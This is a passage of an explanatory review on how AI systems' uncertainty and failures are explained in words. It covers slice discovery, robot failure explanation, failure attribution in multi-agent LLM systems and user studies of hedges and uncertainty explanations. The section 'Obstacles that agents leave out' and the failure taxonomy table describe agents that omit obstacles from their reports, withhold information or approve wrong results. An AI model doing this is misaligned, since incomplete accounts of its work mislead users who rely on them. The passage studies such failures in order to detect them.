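*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a forum post, covers a related ability. The researchers trained models on tasks such as chess and sorting lists, then asked them how they did them. The models had trouble explaining. This may be partly a side effect of the training, since after a lot of it the chess model tended to answer questions about chess with only moves. Such a model would fail to explain itself even if it had access to its own reasoning.

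Some evidence also suggests that a model's written reasoning is less faithful when the model is unsure. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how much an answer depends on the reasoning steps it is supposed to follow from, and how much it depends on other steps. Answers that were less faithful in this sense tended to have higher entropy, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across all the models and datasets. This is only a correlation, and it concerns the reasoning behind answers rather than explanations of doubt. But if the same pattern holds for those explanations, they will be less reliable when the model is more uncertain, which is when they are most needed.

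## How are failures explained in words after they happen?

When a model explains why it is uncertain, no one yet knows whether its answer is right. After a failure, people know the outcome and often have a record of what the system did, so an explanation can cover the error itself. But knowing the outcome makes it easy to produce a convincing story. If a robot drops a cup, almost anything unusual about the attempt, such as a wet handle or a fast movement, can look like the cause.

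### Describing a group of errors

A classifier's mistakes are easier to fix if they have something in common. Models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays, for example, have learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the collapse. These models often make mistakes on patients without a drain, and a missed collapse can be life-threatening. But hospital records may not state whether a drain is visible, so developers can't look up a model's accuracy on these patients.

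Slice discovery is the automatic search for groups like this, which researchers call slices. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps. It first converts each image into a list of numbers, using a network trained on pairs of images and texts, so that a picture of a dog gets similar numbers to the word "dog". It then sorts the images into slices by maximising

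$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i \mid j)\,\big[P(y_i \mid j)\,P(\hat y_i \mid j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

where j is a slice, z_i is the list of numbers for image i, y_i is its true label and ŷ_i is the classifier's prediction. The images in a slice therefore tend to look alike and to share the same kind of error. A larger γ gives more weight to the error and less to appearance. Finally, the method averages the numbers for each slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the remainder. For collapsed lungs without drains, the subtraction removes whatever all collapsed lungs have in common.

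Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a slice on which they knew the model did badly. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. When they tested its descriptions for photographs, the slice's name or a synonym ranked first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%.

The researchers had created these weak slices in three ways. Some were rare in the training data, some broke a correlation the model relied on, and some had many wrong labels. Each problem needs a different remedy, but the description would be the same for all three. Even a correct caption therefore shows where the errors are but not why they occur, as with a heat map over an image.

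In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such groups. They showed 15 students groups of 20 photographs containing an object that a detector often missed, and asked them to describe where the detector does badly. The researchers then gathered photographs that fitted each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the average for that object.

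Among the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs, 73% of those for groups from Domino were correct, compared with 49% for groups from another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random samples of misses. Only the difference between Domino and the random samples was statistically significant.

A group with an obvious theme was no more likely to lead to a correct conclusion. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that because the algorithms look for errors, they may select photographs of the few giraffes behind trees that the detector missed and leave out the many that it found. A person who sees only the misses will naturally conclude that the trees caused them.

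People also described the same group differently. Three participants saw each group. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the two methods, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

Later methods use language models for more of this work. VisDiff, which Lisa Dunlap and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to propose differences between two sets of images, such as those a classifier got wrong and those it got right, based on their captions. Another model then ranks the proposals by how well they separate the sets. This step should reject "giraffes behind trees" if the detector usually finds them. Developers should still check the winning description on images that weren't used to choose it, for the same reason that SHIFT tests subgroups on separate data.

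A description that passes such a check can still leave the cause unknown. One group in the user study consisted of broccoli on pizza. The detector may miss the broccoli because the pieces are small or because melted cheese covers them. To find out which, someone would have to change one of these and run the detector again.

### Telling people why a robot stopped

Robots often need help from people who know nothing about robotics. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what these people need to know to help. They simulated a robot that had to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and created 30 failures by combining five objects with six causes. Participants read one of five kinds of explanation. If something was blocking the robot's view of a milk carton, the explanations would be roughly as follows.

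| Explanation includes | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | – |
| Failed action | The robot couldn't find the milk. |
| Failed action and history | The robot scanned the table but couldn't find the milk. |
| Failed action and context | The robot couldn't find the milk because something is hiding it. |
| Failed action, history and context | The robot scanned the table but couldn't find the milk because something is hiding it. |

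The 70 participants first tried to identify the cause and remedy of six failures without an explanation, then did the same for 12 more with the explanation assigned to them. Participants whose explanation included the context improved significantly more at identifying causes than those whose explanation covered only actions. This is expected, because the context was the cause they had to identify.

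The results were weaker for choosing a remedy, which is a more informative test. People who learned the context improved more than people who received no explanation, but the overall effect of context on remedies was not statistically significant. Each of the five groups had only 13 to 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Das and colleagues then trained a network to write the fullest kind of explanation from the robot's internal state. After training on kitchen failures, it gave exactly the right explanation for about 82% of failures in a simulated office. Some of its mistakes would badly mislead a helper, such as confusing an object that was too far away with one too close to other objects. In a second study with 41 people, the network's explanations worked about as well as handwritten ones. This result may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers had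 chosen the most accurate of ten networks on the same 12 office failures they showed participants.

### From sensor records to an explanation

The network could select from only six causes. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) uses a language model to explain a wider range of failures. Because the language model works with text, the method first converts the robot's sensor records into summaries at three levels.

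The lowest level lists the objects the robot detected, their states and positions, and any sounds. The middle level keeps only the moments when something changed and describes each in a sentence or two, along with the time it happened. The top level describes the scene at the end of each subgoal, such as "put the pot on the burner".

To find a failure, the language model reads the top level and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the robot achieved each subgoal. When it first answers "no", it receives the middle level up to the time of that subgoal and explains what went wrong. If the robot achieved every subgoal but still failed the task, the model looks for a mistake in the plan.

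In one example, a robot had to boil water. At 44 seconds it tried to put the pot on a burner, but its gripper was empty. The earlier records included the sound of something falling at 36 seconds, so the model explained that the robot had dropped the pot on the way to the stove. With only the top level, the model could have reported that the pot was missing but not when or how the robot lost it.

Human judges rated the explanations as correct and informative for 88% of simulated failures in carrying out a plan and 84% of simulated failures in the plan itself. In these simulations, the system received perfect information about which objects were present. On 30 failures of a real robot arm, where the system had to recognise the objects itself, the rates were 69% and 79%. Removing the sound lowered the rate for real failures in carrying out a plan to 50%.

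Liu and colleagues also asked a language model to plan a correction and checked whether following it completed the task. The table shows how the full method and simpler versions of it performed on simulated failures in carrying out a plan.

| Version | Correct explanations | Successful corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88% | 79% |
| Top level of the summary only | 77% | 51% |
| Summary written by a language model | 56% | 65% |
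| All levels, without checking subgoals first | 47% | 60% |
| No explanation | – | 42% |

The explanations clearly helped the planner, which corrected nearly twice as many failures with the full method as it did without an explanation. The version with only the top level explained more failures correctly than the next two versions in the table but corrected fewer, so a correct explanation can evidently leave out information the planner needs. The planner can also sometimes succeed with a poor explanation, because it receives the final state and the goal as well.

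A successful correction is also weak evidence about the original cause. Picking up the pot and putting it on the burner would complete the task whether the robot had dropped it because of a loose grip or a collision. To test whether a loose grip was the cause, someone would have to repeat the run with a firmer grip.

In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) train a model to explain failures directly from images. They start with successful demonstrations in a simulator and alter each one so that it fails in a known way, for example by rotating the gripper too far or making it reach for the wrong object. They cover seven types of failure and produce 49,000 examples, each of which pairs a grid of images from several cameras with the correct explanation. These explanations give the actual cause of each failure, because the researchers know what they changed to produce it.

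AHA was compared with GPT-4o, which received five examples in its prompt. A third model, Claude 3 Sonnet, scored each explanation from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched the correct one.

| Failures | Success or failure recognised: AHA, GPT-4o | Explanation score: AHA, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same simulator | 70%, 61% | 0.77, 0.78 |
| A different simulator | 100%, 97% | 0.63, 0.63 |
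| Real robot | 64%, 57% | 0.47, 0.42 |

AHA was better at recognising failures, but on this score its explanations were better only for the real robot, where both models did worst. Two measures of similarity in wording favoured AHA more strongly, but it had trained on explanations with much the same wording. (Both models date from 2024, and newer general models may well do better.)

Replacing a GPT-4 model with AHA in three robot systems raised success rates by 22, 37 and 5 percentage points. The 5-point gain came in a system that used the model only to check whether a step had succeeded. The 37-point gain came in one that used it both to explain failed plans and to reject bad ones, so better explanations may account for only part of that gain. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the failures in its training data.

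### The nearest action that would have worked

*Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) explains a robot's failure by comparing it with the most similar action that would probably have succeeded. Success is therefore the foil in Miller's sense. In the paper's main example, a robot tries to stack one cube on another.

The researchers simulated 20,000 attempts with random values for the upper cube's horizontal position, the height of the drop and the colours of both cubes. They used the simulations to learn a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable. Because the values were random, a link between the height and the outcome could not be due to a hidden third factor. The network correctly left out the colours.

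To explain a failure, the method divides each variable into intervals and changes one variable by one interval at a time. It tries all single changes first, then pairs of changes, and so on, and stops as soon as the predicted chance of success exceeds 80%.

Suppose the robot dropped the cube from 5 cm, with the cube 1.5 cm off centre. The predicted chance of success was 58%. Lowering the drop by one interval raises it to 91%, so the explanation is that the robot dropped the cube from too high. But Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro point out that moving the cube closer to the centre would also have been enough. The robot's explanation depends only on which variable the search tries first.

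The 58% is also a problem for both explanations. An attempt like this usually succeeds, so the cube may have fallen by chance, and repeating the same action might have worked. People can overlook this after a failure because they tend to look for a mistake that made it inevitable.

The network's predictions matched real robots only moderately well, scoring 70% for cubes and 72% for dropping balls into containers. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro give examples of explanations, but don't count how often the suggested change would have made a real failed attempt succeed. Their follow-up paper, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, covers failures that begin with an earlier action. *Robot Pouring* (2025) presents a related method that explains a spill with a range of values rather than a single nearest alternative.

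### Which agent, and which step?

Software agents can fail in more complicated ways because a task may involve several agents and more than a hundred steps. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that made the task fail.

Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures in each category, based on an analysis of more than 200 task records.

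| Category | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 42% | An agent ignores an explicit instruction |
| Coordination between agents | 37% | An agent withholds information or ignores another agent's input |
| Verification | 21% | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong result |

These labels describe what happened, which may not be what caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to another agent system and found that verification failures strongly predicted task failure. But an agent can approve a wrong result only if something has already gone wrong, so this link follows partly from how the label is defined. Changing the system is a better test of what caused the failure. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the taxonomy's developers tried defining the agents' roles more clearly and coordinating them differently, and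 found that this was not enough.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tried to locate the cause of each failure. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. If Z(τ) is 1 when the record τ ends in failure and 0 when it ends in success, and τ^(t) is the record with the mistake at step t corrected, then step t is a decisive error if

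$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z\big(\tau^{(t)}\big) = 0$$

If there are several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

Suppose a team of agents has to find the price of a museum ticket. At step 1, a planner asks for "the ticket price". At step 2, a browsing agent opens last year's price list. At step 4, a checker approves the wrong price. Opening the current list or checking more carefully would have prevented the failure, so steps 2 and 4 are both decisive, and step 2, the earlier one, is the cause. But a more precise request at step 1 might also have prevented it. If the vague request counts as a mistake, the cause could be step 1 instead, and the formula leaves that to someone's judgement.

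The definition is counterfactual, but Zhang and colleagues describe no reruns. Three experts spent 84 hours in total reading the records and choosing the responsible agent and step. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their choices and settled those by discussion. Their guidelines allowed for "some subjectivity" and told them to choose the agent with the most serious mistake, which may not be the earliest decisive one.

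The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could reproduce these choices. It read the whole record at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly divided the record in half and chose the half more likely to contain the mistake. The table gives averages over automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
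|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole record at once was the best method for identifying the agent, but it was worse than chance at identifying the step. The best method for steps was only 2.6 points better than chance. On records of more than 90 steps, all three methods scored close to zero. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better than GPT-4o.

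The methods were more useful in aggregate. For the hand-built system, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often caused failures. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve.

### Running the task again

Accuracy on Who&When measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong. Some newer methods keep that agreement as their standard. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a language model judge whether repairing a step would have prevented the failure, and describes this as consistent with how the experts worked. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) also relies on a language model's judgement about what would have happened.

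Other researchers do rerun tasks. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replaces the expert's label with the outcome of a rerun, so a diagnosis gets credit if acting on it makes the task succeed. The paper lists several earlier methods that also use reruns, but mainly to build training labels or to check their own proposals. It describes the step accuracies reported on Who&When as still low. It also cites work that found attribution is more accurate with complete records and reproducible environments.

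Reruns can give different results from the original definition. In the definition by Zhang and colleagues, the steps after the corrected one are adjusted "to ensure correctness". *ReCast* (2026) instead lets the system continue by itself after the correction. If the museum team also made an unrelated arithmetic mistake at step 5, correcting the price list would rescue the task under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but in a rerun the team might repeat the arithmetic mistake.

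A single rerun is also unreliable because agents behave somewhat randomly. Suppose the museum team would succeed in 40% of reruns from step 2 with no correction at all, because the browsing agent sometimes opens the right list. A useless correction would then appear to work 40% of the time. A fairer measure is

$$\text{effect}_t = P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ repeated})$$

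estimated from many runs of each kind. If 90% of the corrected runs succeed, the effect is 50 percentage points. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) follows a similar idea. It redraws a step from the agent's own possible actions and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. The paper validates the method on artificial failures with known causes.

Rerunning a long task many times is expensive. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) adds that the reruns can be hard to interpret, because later steps may differ for reasons unrelated to the change. Its method edits the information available to the agent at one decision point instead of rerunning the whole task. This can help show, for example, whether a necessary fact was missing or buried among other material. However, a better decision at that point doesn't guarantee that the task would have succeeded.

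### When several stories fit

Reruns can show that a correction works, but not that the explanation behind it is the only correct one. In the museum example, a rerun would confirm both the explanation involving the browsing agent and the one involving the checker. *ReplayRCA* acknowledges that an effective repair need not be the earliest cause of a failure.

Methods that have to name one step use rules to choose between such stories. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, for instance, uses a prompt with one rule that favors the earliest step if a mistake spread through the data, and another for the first step that made recovery impossible. Such rules can be sensible for assigning responsibility, but they are conventions, and a developer might reasonably prefer to improve the checker because it could catch many other mistakes too.

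*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) returns every smallest set of changes that would have rescued the task, rather than choosing one. This gives two sets of one step each if either the browsing agent or the checker could have rescued the task, and one set of two steps if the team needed both the right price list and the right arithmetic. A ranking of steps can't show this difference, because it might put the same two steps at the top in both cases.

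If the test is a real rerun, the second case also has no decisive error, because neither correction is enough alone. For a similar reason, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows each failure to have several labels.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

All of this assumes that someone knows there was a failure. Users often rely on the agent's own report, which may leave out an obstacle that blocked the work, such as a missing file.

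Such an omission can do a lot of harm. If the December sales file is missing and an agent reports an annual total based on the other eleven months without mentioning the gap, the user has no reason to look for a mistake.

Reports of obstacles are also easier to test than most explanations of failure. Researchers can remove the December file and check whether the agent reports it missing, then restore the file and check that the agent no longer does. If the agent never reports the missing file, they can repeat the task with an added instruction to list any obstacles. If that works, the agent was capable of reporting the file, and the omission is probably easier to fix than a model's inability to describe its own range of answers.

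## Do people decide better when told why a system is unsure?

Telling people why an AI system is unsure helps if they then accept more of its correct advice, reject more of its wrong advice, or know better what to check next. People can like an explanation or call it helpful without deciding any better, so researchers have to measure decisions separately from how people rate the explanation.

Making people more cautious isn't enough to improve their decisions either. Suppose half of a system's 100 answers are wrong, and a user accepts 80% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The user makes the right choice 50 times, by accepting 40 correct answers and rejecting 10 wrong ones. If a warning lowers both acceptance rates to 60%, the user still makes the right choice 50 times (30 plus 20). If the system is right 90 times out of 100, the same warning lowers the number of right choices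 from 74 to 58.

### Numbers and hedges

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants made their own prediction first, then chose between it and a model's. On their own they were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. When they could see the model's confidence score, they deferred to the model more when it was confident, as they should, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

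Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the same cases were hard for both people and the model. When the model was confident, people usually agreed with it already. When it was unsure, their own guesses were no better than its prediction, so relying on them instead wouldn't have helped. Some participants were also given the person's marital status when the model wasn't, but this made no significant difference to accuracy. Leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so having it probably wasn't much of an advantage.

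In a follow-up experiment, nine people saw a chart instead of the score. The chart showed how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and it had no detectable effect on their reliance or accuracy. Nine people are too few to rule out much, and the chart explained the prediction rather than the model's uncertainty about it.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges, which express doubt without giving a cause. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge like the one in the title. In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but".

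| Group | Agreed with the AI answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers shown | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy, but impersonal hedges had no significant effect. An explanation of uncertainty should therefore have to improve accuracy more than both a simple hedge and a numerical estimate of uncertainty.

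However, the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Participants who saw first-person hedges were about as accurate when an answer was hedged (75.7%) as when it was not (73.6%). The hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system. That helped because the system was wrong so often that people did at least as well without it. With a system that is usually right, the same wariness could make decisions worse.

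### Liking, understanding and deciding

People in Kim and colleagues' study made better decisions with the system that used first-person hedges, but they were less willing to use it in future. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by contrast, participants became more confident over the course of the task, but their accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation.

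*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that people were less confident in their decisions when a forecast came with a display of its uncertainty. Their confidence was not significantly related to their performance on the task, so the drop alone is weak evidence of whether the display helped or harmed them.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, tested explanations of a model's confidence score. In one example, a model predicted with 57.8% confidence that a service worker earned less than $50,000. The explanation was that the model would have made the same prediction for a manager, but with 30.1% confidence. In two studies with 180 participants in total, those who saw such explanations were better than those who saw none at picking which of three people the model would be most confident about. They also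 trusted the model more.

That is good evidence of better understanding. But greater trust is an improvement only if the predictions are reliable enough to justify it, and the studies didn't test whether people accepted the correct ones. Le and colleagues leave decision-making to future work.

Giving a score a more specific name does not explain why a system is unsure. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), people saw the same score labelled either as a quality of an explanation, such as its visual fidelity, or simply as "AI confidence". Their accuracy and their reliance on wrong answers were nearly identical with either label. Explanations may still affect how people use a number. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, but that the quality of its explanation substantially changed the effect of confidence.

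### Reasons for doubt compared with a score

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, directly compared giving reasons for uncertainty with giving only a score. They asked 208 crowdworkers to assess eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict (true or false) and its certainty as a percentage. One group also read CLUE-generated reasons for the level of certainty. Another group read reasons for the verdict, and a third read only a sentence repeating the verdict and the score.

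All three groups could click to open the two documents behind the verdict without leaving the page. They then chose to use the AI's prediction or do more research. The verdict was wrong for four of the eight claims.

| | Reasons for uncertainty | Reasons for verdict | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
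| Accepted correct or declined wrong advice | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Average rating for helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people relied on the system (p = 0.164), and there was no sign that its effect depended on whether the advice was correct (p = 0.909). People who read reasons for uncertainty accepted wrong advice less often than those who saw only the score, but they accepted correct advice slightly less often too. Overall, they made a suitable choice about one percentage point more often.

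Participants rated both kinds of explanation as significantly more helpful than the repeated score. They reported using the explanations in about 60% of their decisions, compared with 34% for the repeated score. Their confidence in their own decisions and their trust in the system were about the same in all three groups.

Some participants used the reasons for uncertainty to judge when to trust the system less, but one found some of them "very contradictory and confused". In one example from the study, the claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model judged this false, with 31% certainty. One document denied that a professor had said windmills will "never generate" the energy invested in them. The explanation listed this denial as a reason for more certainty, but listed the words "never generate" from the same denial as a reason for less.

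The reasons for the verdict were much clearer, and a reader could check them. They were that the original quotation was about badly placed windmills, and that one on a good site could generate the energy used to build it within three years. The reasons for uncertainty mostly showed which phrases the model had connected, so the experiment may have tested these particular explanations more than the general idea of explaining uncertainty.

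### How much can one experiment show?

The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a smaller one. People accepted wrong advice 90 times out of 280 when given reasons for uncertainty, and 98 times out of 276 when given the score alone. If every decision were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 11 percentage points fewer acceptances with reasons to about 4 more. The real interval is probably wider, because each person made several decisions and everyone saw the same eight claims. Giving reasons could therefore still reduce mistakes by a useful amount. With only eight claims, one confusing explanation also affects an eighth of a group's decisions.

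Warren and colleagues deliberately balanced the claims so that the model was wrong as often when its certainty was high as when it was low, which made the certainty score a poor guide. Participants still accepted 63% of the advice with high certainty and 47% of the advice with low certainty. Even a perfect explanation of such a score couldn't show people which verdicts were right, unless it also exposed a mistake in how the model had read the evidence. An explanation might help more when the score is usually informative.

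The researchers also edited the explanations by hand to make their structure and length consistent, and added a link to the certainty score where it was missing. People might therefore respond less well to unedited explanations. CLUE had weak results for faithfulness in Sun and colleagues' own tests, so the experiment can't establish how people would respond to an accurate diagnosis.

The biggest complication is that participants could easily read the evidence themselves. In a pilot, the researchers asked a few volunteers whether each claim was true, and the volunteers often read the documents and ignored the AI system. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Even then, participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source, and only three of the 208 never opened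 a document.

People who saw only the score seem to have made up for the missing explanation by reading more. If so, the explanations saved the other groups some reading without making their decisions noticeably worse, which is useful even if it doesn't improve decisions. The result might change if the documents were long or harder to reach. In Kim and colleagues' study, where the sources were links to other websites, participants clicked on at least one link for only about a third of the answers. Repeating the newer experiment with the documents hidden from half of the participants would show whether access to the documents had made the explanations redundant.

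### What fact-checkers and doctors do with a reason

The participants were also not professionals, and professionals may want different things from an explanation. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents, and eight of them discussed a need for explanations of uncertainty. The researchers began asking about this after noticing that interviewees were sensitive to confidence scores, so some of the eight may not have raised it themselves. Some interviewees dealt with conflicting scores by running several tools and comparing the results.

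Fact-checkers often can't find the information they need, so they contact officials or academics. One described asking environmental experts whether a number was realistic. Warren and colleagues conclude that a tool should detect when evidence is missing and explain what is missing, so that the fact-checker can look for it. The later experiment offered "do more research" as a single option, so it couldn't measure whether the reasons had helped anyone choose what to look for.

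What people ask for in interviews may not improve their work. The same paper cites a study in which written explanations helped members of the public identify false information but didn't help journalists. Professionals may already notice the information in an explanation without being given it.

Wang and colleagues developed a method that divides a model's uncertainty among the features of an input. They showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. With the score alone, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The experts then saw which parts of each image had contributed to the uncertainty and reported whether this changed their confidence in the prediction.

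Experts' confidence tended to rise when the prediction was correct, and to fall when it was wrong and the uncertainty was high. Results were mixed for the 15 responses to wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four of them, experts became more confident in the wrong answer because the explanation matched their own sources of doubt. This is a serious risk even with accurate explanations, since a model can correctly identify what makes a case difficult and still give the wrong answer.

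The study had no comparison group that looked at the images again without an explanation, so a second look may have caused some of the changes. The experts also reported only changes in confidence, not new decisions. With five people and three images of each kind, the study is at most a reason to run a larger experiment.

### When the user can act on the cause

These results may mean that giving reasons for uncertainty adds little once people can see the evidence. This is plausible for fact-checking with short documents, because anyone who reads two conflicting studies can see the conflict. Developers would then do better to make the documents easy to open and read than to write longer explanations. But this argument doesn't apply when the evidence doesn't show why the system is unsure. For example, a radiologist can't tell from a sharp X-ray that the classifier had no training images from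 that make of scanner.

The other reading is that users had few ways to act on the cause of the uncertainty, so researchers have not yet tested reasons in a setting where they should matter most. The oncologist who asked how much a patient smoked was acting on a cause, but nobody tested whether the answer would improve the prediction. The robot study described earlier did ask people to choose a remedy, but explaining the context had no clear benefit.

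Both readings may be right, for different tasks. To find out, researchers could give radiologists cases where the AI is uncertain for a known reason, and let them accept the prediction, retake the image, consult a colleague or order another test, each with realistic drawbacks. One group would see only the uncertainty score, another would also see the true cause of the uncertainty, and a third would see the score with a cause from a different case. If the true cause helps, the second group should choose better remedies and make fewer mistakes than the other two. If a wrong cause helps just as much, the benefit probably comes from extra caution or attention, not from knowing why the AI is uncertain.
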